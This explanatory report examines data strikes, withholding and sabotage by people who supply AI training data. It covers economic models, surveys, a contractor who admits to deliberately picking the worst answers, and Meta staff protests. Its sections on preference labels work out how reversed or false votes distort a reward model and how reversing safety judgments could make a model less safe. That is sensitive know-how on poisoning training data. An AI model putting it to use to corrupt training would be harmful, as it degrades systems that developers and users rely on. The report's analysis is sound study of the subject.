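# Data strikes and deliberate sabotage by people whose work trains AI

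## Where does AI training depend on people who could withhold or spoil their data?

Modern AI models learn from examples, and people produce a large share of them. Some never agreed to help but answered a question on a forum or posted a photograph that a company later collected. Companies also hire labelers, who rate, rank, correct or tag examples, and demonstrators, who are recorded performing tasks for a model or robot to imitate. At least one large company, Meta, has recorded its own staff at their computers. Users also contribute data when they rate a chatbot's answers.

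A company that needs this data needs some cooperation from the people who produce it. In a data strike, a group withholds or deletes its data to put pressure on whoever trains models on it. An individual worker can also withhold quietly, by supplying less or keeping back the useful part of what they know, without supplying anything false. In data sabotage, people deliberately supply wrong or useless data so that the model learns worse. Security researchers use a wider term, data poisoning, for placing chosen data in a training set to damage or steer a model, whatever the motive.

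A union of Alphabet workers and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of those surveyed, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. The sample is small, the survey's organizers are advocates for workers, and holding these beliefs does not mean workers would withhold or spoil their data. What a discontented worker could do also depends on which stage of training they work on.

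### Web text and written demonstrations

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The people who wrote that text supply the data. The pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with gambling legislation, plant breeders' rights and other scraps of web text.

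A single author can change very little at this stage. One page is a tiny part of the training data, and its author usually doesn't know whether a developer has collected it. The author can try to block the programs that copy the page, plant misleading text in it, or take it down, though taking it down doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

Developers then turn the pretrained model into an assistant through several further steps, together called post-training. In the first, instruction fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts, token by token. Anyone who writes these answers influences the model directly, because it is trained to reproduce the answer itself, including any bad habit or missing step. People used to write most of the answers, but according to Lambert, models have largely replaced them, since strong models now write better answers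 at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. A strike by ordinary answer-writers would therefore probably do a developer little harm today, though a strike by the few people who can solve problems that models still fail might do considerable harm.

### Preference data and the reward model

The next step uses preference data. A labeler sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The developer uses many such records to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then trains the main model to produce answers that score well. The labelers' choices therefore affect what the main model is rewarded for.

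The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5.

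In training the developer works backward: the choices are known and the scores have to fit them. Suppose 100 labelers judge one pair and 73 pick A. The score gap that fits best is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Now let ten of those 73 mark B although they think A is better. The split becomes 63 to 37 and the gap falls to 0.53, roughly half. If the same ten people had refused to answer, the split would have been 63 to 27 and the gap 0.85. If ten labelers picked at random had refused, the gap would on average have hardly moved. A false vote does more than a missing one, because it removes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. (Developers rarely buy a hundred votes on one pair. The reward model generalizes across many similar pairs, so this arithmetic gives the direction of the effect and says little about its size in practice.)

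A vote affects training more when the reward model gave it a low probability. The penalty for each record is −log P, where P is that probability. If the model scores A one point above B, a vote for A incurs a penalty of 0.31 and a vote for B incurs 1.31, and the vote for B pushes the gap between the scores about 2.7 times as hard. A single false label therefore has more effect on a clear-cut pair than on a close one.

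Developers' need for people is less settled for preference data than for written answers. Lambert reports that in academic work preference data generated by models performs about as well as human data, yet the leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. They buy it from vendors in weekly batches. In one example, a smaller contract worth about $500,000 runs for around six weeks, and the buyer plans to discard some of the data for poor quality, more of it from the early batches than the later ones. Delay may hurt buyers more than bad data, because they have to book labelers for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. A walkout in a scarce specialty would therefore be harder to cover than one among generalists.

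### Tasks and grading rubrics

For some problems, a program can check the model's answer. It compares the answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer, or runs tests on a piece of code, and gives the model a reward of 1 or 0. People still write many of the problems, answers and tests, and someone who writes a wrong answer key trains the model toward the wrong answer.

No program can check this way whether a retirement plan is sound, so developers use rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the automatic check as a special case in which the rubric's only criterion is whether the output matches the known answer. In the general case, a judge, usually another model, decides which criteria a response meets, and the weights of those criteria determine the reward.

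Rubric-writing is perhaps the easiest place for an expert to withhold knowledge unnoticed, because a deliberate omission would be hard to tell from an oversight. A financial adviser might write a rubric for retirement plans that gives 5 points for dealing with the tax on withdrawals, 3 for stating how much the client will spend and 2 for plain language. A plan that ignores tax but does the rest scores 5 out of 10. If the adviser leaves out the tax criterion, the same plan scores 5 out of 5 and training reinforces it, even though nothing in the shorter rubric is false.

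Language models, rather than experts, write some rubrics. Lambert reproduces instructions for one to produce 7 to 20 weighted criteria for a science question. But the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers work in which experts wrote the criteria for complex instructions, and the gains carried over to new tasks in models from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

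### Recordings of people at work

Models that operate a computer need examples of people clicking, typing and moving between programs, and the web contains few of these. For *OpenCUA* (2025), researchers hired people through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies and gave them a list of about 200 applications and websites. A tool on each person's own computer recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard in the background. *CUA-Suite* (2026) offers some 10,000 demonstrated tasks in 87 applications, with explanatory notes averaging 497 words per step. It contains about 55 hours of video, more than 2.5 times as much as the largest previous open dataset. With so little data available, a modest number of skilled people could affect at least open research by declining to contribute. Robots can learn in a similar way from recordings of physical work.

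Demonstrators choose how to complete a task, and they can leave out shortcuts an experienced user would take. In *OpenCUA* they could also review and edit a recording before submitting it. The researchers did not ask for flawless recordings, because a model trained only on correct steps gets no training in detecting and correcting mistakes, so a clumsy recording can still be useful.

Employers can collect AI training data by recording employees who were hired for other work. In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it would collect their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with periodic screenshots, to train AI agents. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) quotes a memo, first reported by Reuters, stating that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". Meta at first gave them no way to opt out. Business Standard's *Meta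 tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that by September Meta had suspended the program after protests and an internal data leak, and had not explained whether it had trained any model on the recordings.

### Who does the paid work now

Pay varies widely. The workers in the Communications Workers of America survey reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, while platforms recruit specialized professionals for $100 an hour or more, according to *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026). *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (InvestmentNews, 2026) describes a listing from Mercor, a startup that sells training data to AI companies. The listing offered experienced financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to help build and test systems that do advisory work. Their tasks included auditing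 how a model constructs a portfolio or plans retirement withdrawals.

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages a little over $130 each, not much more than an hour's pay at advertised rates. Either most contractors work short days or most earn well below those rates.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) says AI training jobs attract professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second gig, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Their influence over the AI varies, as does their pay. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* features four freelance journalists. One of them, Darius Osborne, checked AI-generated videos for Meta against quality standards. Another, Khaleda Khan, corrected transcripts for xAI's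 chatbot Grok and traced how it had arrived at invented facts. Bettina Blass spent a year and a half with a German startup writing the rules its tool uses to turn press releases into news articles, such as putting the most important facts first. If Blass had withheld a rule, the tool might have lacked it, whereas a labeler in Osborne's position probably supplies one set of judgments among many.

### Three levers

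All these forms of dependence give people some power over companies. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) names this power "data leverage" and describes three ways to use it. The paper focuses on users of online platforms rather than paid labelers.

| Lever | What people do | Main obstacles | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Withhold or delete data | Participants lose some benefit of the service; deletion may need legal backing | Small for a small group, potentially huge for a large one |
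| Data poisoning | Contribute harmful data | Takes time and sometimes expertise; deceptive and possibly illegal | Potentially large even for a small group, until the company finds a defense |
| Conscious data contribution | Give data to a competitor | Data may be hard to transfer; sharing it can expose other people | Large for a small group if the competitor has little data |

The difference between the first and third levers comes from diminishing returns. The millionth example usually improves a model less than the thousandth did, so a few hundred people who leave a giant platform barely affect it, but they can noticeably help a newcomer by giving it their data. Strikers can have more effect by choosing which data to remove or by recruiting the heaviest users. Even if a company erases their records, it can keep the model that learned from them. Regulators can prevent this, and Vincent and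 colleagues cite a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos and the face recognition models trained on them.

Poisoning data can have a similar effect to a strike, because a company that detects the bad data and deletes it ends up with less data. Poisoning still differs ethically because it involves deception and can harm other users, for example when the damaged system supports medical decisions. Vincent and colleagues say that whether a given act counts as political dissent or sabotage depends on the society and the details of the case.

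The framework applies less well to paid workers. A user who stops writing reviews loses little, but a labeler who stops labeling loses the day's wages, and someone else may take the task. Conscious data contribution would mean working for a rival developer, which is hard to do on purpose when vendors hide the client's name. Workers have one advantage over the public, though, because their data goes straight into training.

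### Four reasons for the same bad label

A developer who finds a strange label cannot assume that anyone meant harm. For example, a labeler comparing two summaries of a news story might mark the fuller one as better even though it has one date wrong and the shorter one is accurate.

- In honest error, the labeler meant to choose the more accurate summary and missed the wrong date.
- In honest disagreement, the labeler saw the wrong date and still thinks that the fuller summary serves readers better.
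- In labeler gaming, the labeler read neither summary and clicked B to collect the fee.
- In sabotage, the labeler knows that A is better and marks B so that the model will learn worse.

The dataset contains the same entry, B preferred to A, in each case. Innocent explanations are common enough that they have to be the starting assumption. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says people judge preferences under time pressure and ambiguity, so reasonable labelers may differ, and warns that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work.

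*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models gaming by adding a commitment parameter to the Bradley–Terry formula, which multiplies the difference between the scores. At 1, the labeler follows the formula, so A wins 73% of the time in the earlier example. At 0, the labeler picks at random and A wins half the time. The paper's range stops at 0, but a saboteur who reversed every judgment would have a value of −1, and A would win only 27% of the time. Random clicking makes it harder for the reward model to learn what people prefer, while consistent reversal teaches it the opposite of their preferences. A careful saboteur would reverse only some judgments, and reversing half of them at random would produce the same 50% as never reading the summaries.

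## Why would someone who trains AI hold back or spoil the work?

Once an AI system has learned a worker's skill, the employer may need that worker less. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, tested how US workers react to that prospect and built a mathematical model of how it affects their pay. Most people in the experiment held managerial, technical or office jobs, and few if any were labelers, but employers can also record office work and use it to train AI. Everyone in the experiment also earned money by answering online surveys, which companies now build models to do.

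### What people did when they learned how AI uses their work

In early 2025 the researchers recruited 1,039 employed Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant watched one of two short animations about what AI can do at work. The treatment version added that employers can train AI on call recordings, keystrokes and other records, and that the AI can keep using a person's expertise after they leave. Much of this was probably new to the participants, since fewer than one in ten had correctly answered all three questions about the role of human data in building AI before the video.

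Participants then said whether they would share five things with their employer: a recorded demonstration of their skills, detailed documentation, additional monitoring, work-related messages from personal accounts, and their personal AI prompts. The control group was unwilling about 13% of the time. The treatment raised this by 4.4 percentage points, the 35% rise in withholding that the paper reports. The effect was largest for personal AI prompts, at 6 points. For recorded demonstrations it was 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

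The researchers also asked how people would behave under monitoring. They counted slower work, worse work and avoidance of monitored systems as "sandbagging", which rose by 19%, a change too small to be statistically significant. Most of the rise came from people who would avoid monitored systems. The share who said they would lower the quality of their work barely moved, from 7.5% to 7.7%. So the video made people more inclined to hide what they know, and no more inclined to say they would do bad work. (People may of course be reluctant to admit the second, even in a survey.)

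All of these answers are stated intentions. The 2025 experiment came closer to testing a real decision. The researchers asked participants for permission to use that day's survey answers to develop AI, and participants could refuse without penalty. In the control group 95% agreed, and the treatment lowered this by about 3 percentage points.

In the March 2026 version, the researchers offered 971 people from Prolific a $10 bonus each for survey answers they had already given, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. The treatment video now explained that AI could learn from those answers. In the control group, 25% turned down the bonus, compared with 41% of those who had seen the treatment video.

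Much of the gap between the 3-point and 16-point effects comes from the control groups, which refused about 5% of the time in 2025 and 25% in 2026. Relative to those baselines, the treatment raised refusals by 57% in the first version and 64% in the second, although the first figure is imprecise. The 2026 control group's higher refusal rate is harder to explain, since a payment should make refusal rarer. Perhaps an offer of cash made people take the question seriously, while a request for consent is easy to agree to without much thought. The new video's mention of participants' own answers may also have made the treatment stronger.

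The $10 result is the best evidence here because people gave up money to keep their data out of AI training. But they refused openly, and the data were survey answers rather than the knowledge they use in their main job. Neither version provides evidence of anyone hiding expertise from an employer or submitting false data.

### Why hiding knowledge can pay

The model in *Labor as Capital* has two periods, the present and the future. In the first, a firm and a worker agree on a wage, and the worker then decides how much of their knowledge to show on the job. The firm records the work and trains an AI system on it. In the second, the firm and the worker bargain over pay again.

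The firm doesn't know what the worker knows, so it cannot tie the wage to how much knowledge the worker shows. Neither side can commit now to a later wage. A worker who shows a lot today therefore has no guarantee of sharing in what the firm later gains from it.

AI matters in the model because it gives the firm a fallback. Without AI, a firm that fails to reach an agreement gets nothing from that job. With AI it still gets some output, so a breakdown costs it less and the worker has to accept less. The second-period wage is:

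wage = γ × (θ − α)

Here θ is what the worker can produce, α is what the AI can produce after training on the first period's records, and γ is the worker's share of the difference. If the AI can do the job as well as the worker, the wage falls to zero.

A simplified example with one worker shows the incentives, using illustrative numbers that don't come from the paper. A worker who shows everything they know produces 100 in each period, and the two sides split the gains from their agreement equally. The AI's output is 0.6 times the knowledge the worker showed in the first period. The worker can hide half of their knowledge at no cost.

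| Case | First period: worker / firm | Second period: worker / firm | Total: worker / firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
| AI, worker unaware | 50 / 50 | 20 / 80 | 70 / 130 |
| AI, worker aware | 25 / 25 | 35 / 65 | 60 / 90 |

An unaware worker shows everything, and the AI can then produce 60 alone. If the worker and the firm reach an agreement in the second period, that adds only 40, of which the worker gets 20. Total output is the same as without AI, but the worker gets 30 less and the firm gets 30 more.

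An aware worker hides half, so first-period output falls to 50, and a firm that expects this pays only 25. The AI learns less and reaches 30, so agreement in the second period adds 70, and the worker gets half of that, 35.

Both sides end up worse off than without AI because hiding cuts first-period output by 50 and nothing later makes up for it. The worker would earn 70 instead of 60 by promising to show everything, but the firm has no reason to believe the promise, because once the first wage is settled, hiding raises the second from 20 to 35.

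This example splits each period's output separately. Under the paper's own bargaining rule, a worker who foresees the later loss asks for a higher first wage to make up for it, and the same numbers then give 75 to each side, which is still a loss for both. Cullen and colleagues prove that the firm and every worker lose if workers can hide everything without effort or penalty and the AI never outperforms them. Under other conditions the firm may well gain, for example if workers can't hide much or if the AI becomes better than the people it learned from.

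### Who should own the records?

Cullen and colleagues compare three solutions. A ban on using work records for AI removes the reason to hide anything and, in the example, returns each side to 100, but it also loses whatever output the AI could have added.

Under individual ownership, each worker can either withhold their data from the firm or sell it at an agreed price. Workers no longer have a reason to hide knowledge, because a better record is worth at least as much to its owner as a worse one. This works well with a single worker. Without an agreement, the firm would lose the data as well as the worker, so its fallback drops to zero and the worker again earns 50 in the second period.

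Refusing to sell data can fail badly when there are several workers. Suppose three people have the same skills and the AI learns as much from one of them as from all three. If one refuses to sell their record, the firm trains on the other two and its AI still produces 60, so the worker who refused gains no bargaining power. Each person who sells weakens the position of the others, and none of them considers that harm when deciding whether to sell.

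Under collective ownership, the workers bargain as a group, so none of them can undercut a colleague by selling data separately. If talks fail, the firm loses everyone's data. The table applies the paper's formulas to the three identical workers and gives each worker's total over two periods, first for an AI that produces 60% as much as a worker and then for one that produces 120%.

| Arrangement | AI at 60%: worker / firm | AI at 120%: worker / firm |
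|---|---|---|
| Firm owns the data, workers unaware | 70 / 130 | 50 / 170 |
| Ban | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Individual ownership | 70 / 130 | 50 / 170 |
| Collective ownership | 100 / 100 | 110 / 110 |

In this extreme case, individual ownership leaves workers exactly as well off as if they had owned nothing and suspected nothing. Real workers know different things, so each person's data would usually add some value. The result would reverse if an AI needed knowledge from every worker to function, because any one of them could then hold out for a high price. The model excludes that possibility by assuming one worker's data can at least partly substitute for another's.

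In part of the experiment, people asked for less money when reminded of this kind of competition. The researchers asked participants what payment they would require for a 100-minute survey meant to train an AI on their answers. People in the control group asked for $49 on average, or $37 if they had first read that the researchers might use someone else's data if the price was too high. The treatment video raised the asking price by $13 without that reminder and by $4 with it, though neither increase was statistically significant.

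Workers nevertheless liked individual ownership best. Among those who saw the treatment video, 64% supported individual ownership, compared with 46% each for a ban and for collective ownership. (The paper's text gives support for individual ownership as about 70%.) Some AI companies already offer to buy data from individuals. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* describes how a "data procurement worker" approached a journalist.

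Concern about concentrated power is another reason to bargain as a group. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) urges AI safety advocates to support collective bargaining by people who produce information, so that a few AI companies don't end up with too much control.

Under any form of worker ownership, it is hard to decide what belongs to whom. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) points out that a worker's expertise is mixed with company data, obligations to clients and work the employer paid for. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a union would have to divide the proceeds among members whose data differ greatly in value. Their model leaves out such disputes, which makes collective ownership look better than it should.

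### How well the assumptions hold

In the model, workers consider their future pay. A survey of nearly 2,000 US citizens, described in WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market*, gives some support for this. Whether people took up AI at work depended partly on how it affected their current productivity, but more on whether they saw it as useful for their career. The support is indirect because the survey concerned using AI rather than teaching it.

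Some evidence also supports the prediction that pay suffers while people keep their jobs. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) quotes an analysis by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, which found slower wage growth in occupations exposed to AI and no change in employment. Slok attributes this to companies keeping the productivity gains. The pattern fits the model, but it doesn't show that records of the workers' own performance caused the slower wage growth.

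A more doubtful assumption is that a worker who leaves the firm earns nothing. In the example, the firm can't push pay down to 20 if a rival without the AI would offer 50. A worker with good alternatives therefore has less to fear from an employer's private AI system. That protection disappears if every employer in the field can buy the same system.

General-purpose models may also have reduced what workers can gain by keeping their skills to themselves. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) examines contracts on the freelance marketplace Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the work most exposed to AI, a freelancer's skills and experience became weaker predictors of client demand, and price became a stronger one. Freelancers would have faced this change even if they had never shared anything with a client. Withholding protects common skills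 much less well than it protects knowledge that AI developers can't get elsewhere, such as how a particular firm handles its difficult customers.

AI can also make workers more productive, so those who teach it may benefit. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) describes AI that learns from the past actions of all workers and raises the output of those who use it, though relying on it may slow the growth of their own skill. Workers who rely on it also produce worse data for later AI to learn from, because they don't bear the resulting harm themselves. An employer's training data could therefore get worse without anyone intending it.

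In the economic model, the same firm collects a worker's data and later bargains with that worker over pay. This is the biggest difficulty in applying it to people who train AI under contract. The model fits an employee whose employer records their screen, as Meta did. But a financial adviser who writes rubrics through Mercor sells knowledge to an AI developer, while the firms that employ advisers set the adviser's future pay. The adviser may well be helping to lower that pay, but only as one contributor among many.

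### Holding back under piece rates

Workers had reasons to hide what they could do long before AI. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management", called deliberate slow work "soldiering". In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he blamed part of it on employers who paid workers for each item produced. When workers sped up and earned more, employers cut the rate, and after two or three cuts the workers resolved to slow down. His remedy was for managers to collect workers' knowledge and turn it into rules. In *AI and Captured Capital*, Ajunwa (2025) warns that AI is leading to a new scientific management, in which employers use automated systems to gather and exploit what workers know.

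The sociologist Donald Roy worked as a drill operator in a machine shop in 1944 and 1945 and described how operators there restricted output in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). On jobs with generous piece rates, operators stopped at earnings of about $1.25 an hour, although they could have made more, because they expected management to cut the rate if they did. On jobs with poor rates, they took it easy and accepted the guaranteed hourly pay. Management saw low output in both cases and would have had trouble telling the reasons apart.

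Workers hold back when good performance today raises the standard tomorrow. Economists call this problem the ratchet effect, and Lorne Carmichael and Bentley MacLeod analyzed it in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* (2000). Cooperation among workers matters because one fast worker can show the firm how quickly everyone could do the job.

This closely resembles the situation in *Labor as Capital*. In both cases, a firm learns from workers' performance and can't credibly promise not to use what it learns, so workers show less of what they can do. Roy recorded this behavior on a real shop floor, with real pay at stake, which makes it more believable that people will act on the motive Cullen and colleagues describe. His evidence supports withholding more than sabotage, because the operators restricted output by making fewer parts, which didn't require making bad ones.

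The loss also lasts longer with AI. After a firm retimed a job, it still needed operators to run the drill, and they could slow down again. An AI system keeps what it has learned, so a worker who starts hiding knowledge after the recording has ended can affect only later training.

### Who bears the cost and who gets the benefit

The machinists could watch one another and knew who was likely to break ranks. A labeler who works from home may not know anyone else on the project. A labeler who tries to protect an occupation by making a model worse may have to put in extra effort, have work rejected or lose an account. Everyone in the occupation shares any benefit, including people who labeled honestly and collected full pay. Each person would therefore prefer that someone else take the risk. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson made this free-rider problem central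 to the study of groups.

Suppose the earlier example had 1,000 labelers on fixed pay, and the model they train reaches 0.6 of the average knowledge they show. All of them will later bargain over wages against that model. If one labeler hides half of what they know, the model's output falls by 0.03 and everyone's later wage rises by 0.015. The total gain is 15, the same as the lone worker gained by hiding, but the labeler who hid knowledge receives only a thousandth of it. If that person loses even 1 by hiding, it isn't worth doing alone. If all 1,000 hid half of what they know, each would lose 1 and gain 15.

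Labelers who hold back work to protect jobs can expect only a small share of any gain, because it is spread across everyone whose job is at risk. Those people may number in the millions, and most of them never label anything. A developer can also replace labelers who walk out or whose work it rejects. In a small group of rare specialists, each person keeps a larger share of the gain, and the group can more easily agree on a plan.

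In the model by Cullen and colleagues, a worker gains less by hiding what they know once others have taught the AI most of what it needs. If the AI copies the best worker, an equally skilled worker gains nothing by hiding once one colleague has shown it everything. Holding back can therefore be stable while everyone does it and then collapse when a few people stop.

An employee with unusual knowledge who fears replacement therefore has good reason to keep that knowledge private, but the same fear gives a lone labeler among thousands little reason to submit false answers. Their model doesn't distinguish these cases. In it, skipped documentation, avoidance of monitoring and contaminated data all count as ways of withholding that carry some disadvantage for the worker. In practice, submitting false data is more likely to get a worker dismissed than staying silent is, and leaving a criterion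 out of a rubric carries almost no risk by comparison.

### Motives other than losing a job

Some people may spoil data for reasons other than protecting their future wages. The free-rider problem is weaker for them, because they get part of what they want from the act itself.

Resentment over pay and treatment is an obvious possible motive. Besides low wages, the Communications Workers of America report on US data workers lists waits for work, unpaid training time, unclear evaluation standards and sudden loss of access to jobs. Someone who feels cheated may get satisfaction from deliberately mislabeling data, even if it never affects the model. Poor pay also encourages people to rush. This is labeler gaming rather than sabotage, and it is probably more common because it saves the worker time.

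Others object to how companies use their data, whatever happens to their income. In Prolific's *Majority of Survey Participants View AI Replacements with Skepticism* (2026), survey takers wanted ownership and control of "digital twins" built from their data, along with a share of the earnings. The people who turned down $10 in the 2026 experiment may have felt the same way, or they may have worried about privacy or disliked the whole project. The experiment shows that information about AI training changed what they did, but the bargaining model is only one possible explanation.

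Some workers want to slow AI down. Krista Pawloski, who began taking small online tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2008, wrote *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* for In These Times in October 2026. The essay was introduced with the argument that human labor fueled the rise of AI and can also be used to halt it. A strike would fit this argument about collective power as well as sabotage would.

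Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous might want to damage a model even if the work paid well and threatened nobody's livelihood, so higher wages or a share of the profits would do little to dissuade them. But spoiling the data could easily backfire, because developers also use preference data to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. A labeler who reverses those judgments may leave the model just as capable but less safe.

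## What have employees and paid AI trainers been found doing?

Very few people have publicly admitted to spoiling AI training data on purpose. Reporters have found many more who cheat to finish tasks faster, as well as Meta employees who openly protested against the recording of their work. In China, a developer published a tool that removes the useful detail from work documents before an AI system can learn from them, though it isn't clear how many people use it. None of these cases includes evidence that a model got worse.

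### A contractor who picked the worst answers

The clearest admission appears in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published on the news site 404 Media in September 2026. Cox interviewed a contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies. The contractor said they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training. At other times they paid no attention and chose at random, which on its own would look like ordinary labeler gaming. They had felt guilty about the work at the start and now felt they were "getting paid to make AI worse". They expressed no fear for their own job in these remarks.

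The only source for all of this is one anonymous person, who may be exaggerating. The account also doesn't show how common sabotage is, because saboteurs who want to keep the work have good reason to stay quiet.

The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating results too. A rough calculation supports the doubt. If careful labelers prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, someone who picks at random half the time and reverses their judgment the other half would choose A only 38.5% of the time. If that person is one of 300 labelers who all do the same amount of work, the overall share for A falls from 73% to about 72.9%. On a specialist project with ten labelers, it would fall to between 69% and 70%, a more noticeable drop that still leaves A well ahead.

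People recorded to train robots don't seem to have given any comparable account in public. Crude sabotage would also be harder for them to hide. Anyone watching a video of someone folding a towel can see whether the towel ends up folded, whereas a vote for the worse of two answers looks like any other vote. The person being recorded could still work clumsily or leave out a useful trick, and a reviewer would have trouble telling that from inexperience.

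The evidence of intent is stronger in a case that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, investigated and took to court, but that case didn't involve training data. In October 2024 ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company rejected rumors of losses in the tens of millions of dollars and said its commercial products had not suffered. This is still only one side's account. The intern could interfere with the training run itself, which labelers usually can't do, and nothing in ByteDance's statement suggests that the intern feared being replaced by AI.

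### Emptying documents before an AI can use them

In late 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, packages of instructions that users can load to help its model Claude with specialized tasks. Microsoft, OpenAI and more than 20 other AI labs later adopted the format, according to the magazine The World of Chinese (2026). In late March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, created colleague.skill, an open-source tool that applies the idea to a person. It imports a person's daily records from workplace apps such as Feishu and DingTalk, and can then write weekly reports, carry out routine procedures and review code, according to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026). Within days the project had nearly 15,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

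Accounts differ on how serious the project was. Caixin reported that Zhou wanted to preserve the team's institutional memory, while MIT Technology Review described the project as a stunt on April 20. It gave Chinese office workers a phrase for something they already worried about. Many joked that a company no longer had to fear losing the colleague who understood the business best, because it could "distill" that person first.

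Within a week, someone had published a countermeasure called anti-distillation.skill. According to Caixin's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026), an employee can use it to "wash" a knowledge document, replacing the core insights with "correct but useless nonsense", and privately keep the real version. In an invented example, a technician's notes might read, "If payments fail twice in a row, check the security certificate first, because it expires every quarter and nobody gets a warning." The washed version might read, "Investigate payment failures promptly and follow the established procedure." This is correct but would help neither an AI system nor a new colleague.

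A washed document falls between withholding and data sabotage. It contains nothing false, and its author mainly wants to keep the knowledge rather than damage a model. But it is meant to pass as complete, so it deceives the employer in a way that a plain refusal wouldn't, and it can mislead whoever takes over the job. A related tool, keep-a-hand.skill, is closer to simple withholding. It helps workers identify their abilities that are hardest to replace, such as critical judgment, so they can keep those and hand over the standard procedures.

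Unlike the contractor's false votes, these tools target skill files, which an AI system reads while it works and which don't retrain the model. A bad file therefore harms only the people who use it, and an employer who notices can replace it. The damage would last longer if the employer also trained a model on the washed documents.

The tool could matter more by making knowledge easier to hide. Rewriting years of notes by hand is tedious, but software can do it in minutes. That brings an office closer to the effortless hiding that can leave everyone worse off in the model by Cullen and colleagues. The tool can't hide material that is already public. Global Neighbours' *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working*, a copy of the Caixin story, describes a project that set out to distill the books and interviews of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known adviser on college admissions, shortly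 after his death.

Nobody seems to know how often employees use anti-distillation.skill. Caixin reported more than 4 million views for it, and MIT Technology Review reported 5 million likes for a video. These figures show that the idea was popular, but not how many people handed a washed document to an employer or whether any AI system performed worse as a result.

### Open protest at Meta

Meta's staff had strong reasons to resist when the company began recording their computer use in April 2026, under a program called the Model Capability Initiative. In a memo, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. The same week, Meta confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when one employee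 asked about opting out, Bosworth replied that they couldn't on a work laptop. Staff in Europe were exempt because privacy law there prevents this kind of tracking. Meta said it wouldn't use the recordings in performance reviews.

Employees responded publicly on May 12, leaving flyers in meeting rooms, in restrooms and by vending machines at several US offices. They called the program an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked colleagues to sign a petition. According to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026), the flyers cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects US workers who organize to improve their conditions. The law probably would not have protected someone who secretly corrupted the recordings. In Britain, Meta employees had begun a drive to join a union, United Tech and Allied Workers.

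The petition eventually gathered more than 1,800 signatures, a little over 2% of Meta's workforce before the layoffs. According to Business Standard, the signers' worries included the capture of passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that Meta would use the data to build systems that could replace them. Signing therefore didn't necessarily mean objecting to training one's own replacement, since many people would object to an employer seeing their passwords for any purpose.

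In early June Meta gave some ground, letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask to leave the program. In the memo, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*, Meta acknowledged concerns about personal data and battery life, and a desire for more control. The organizers still demanded that Meta scrap the program "entirely, immediately, forever".

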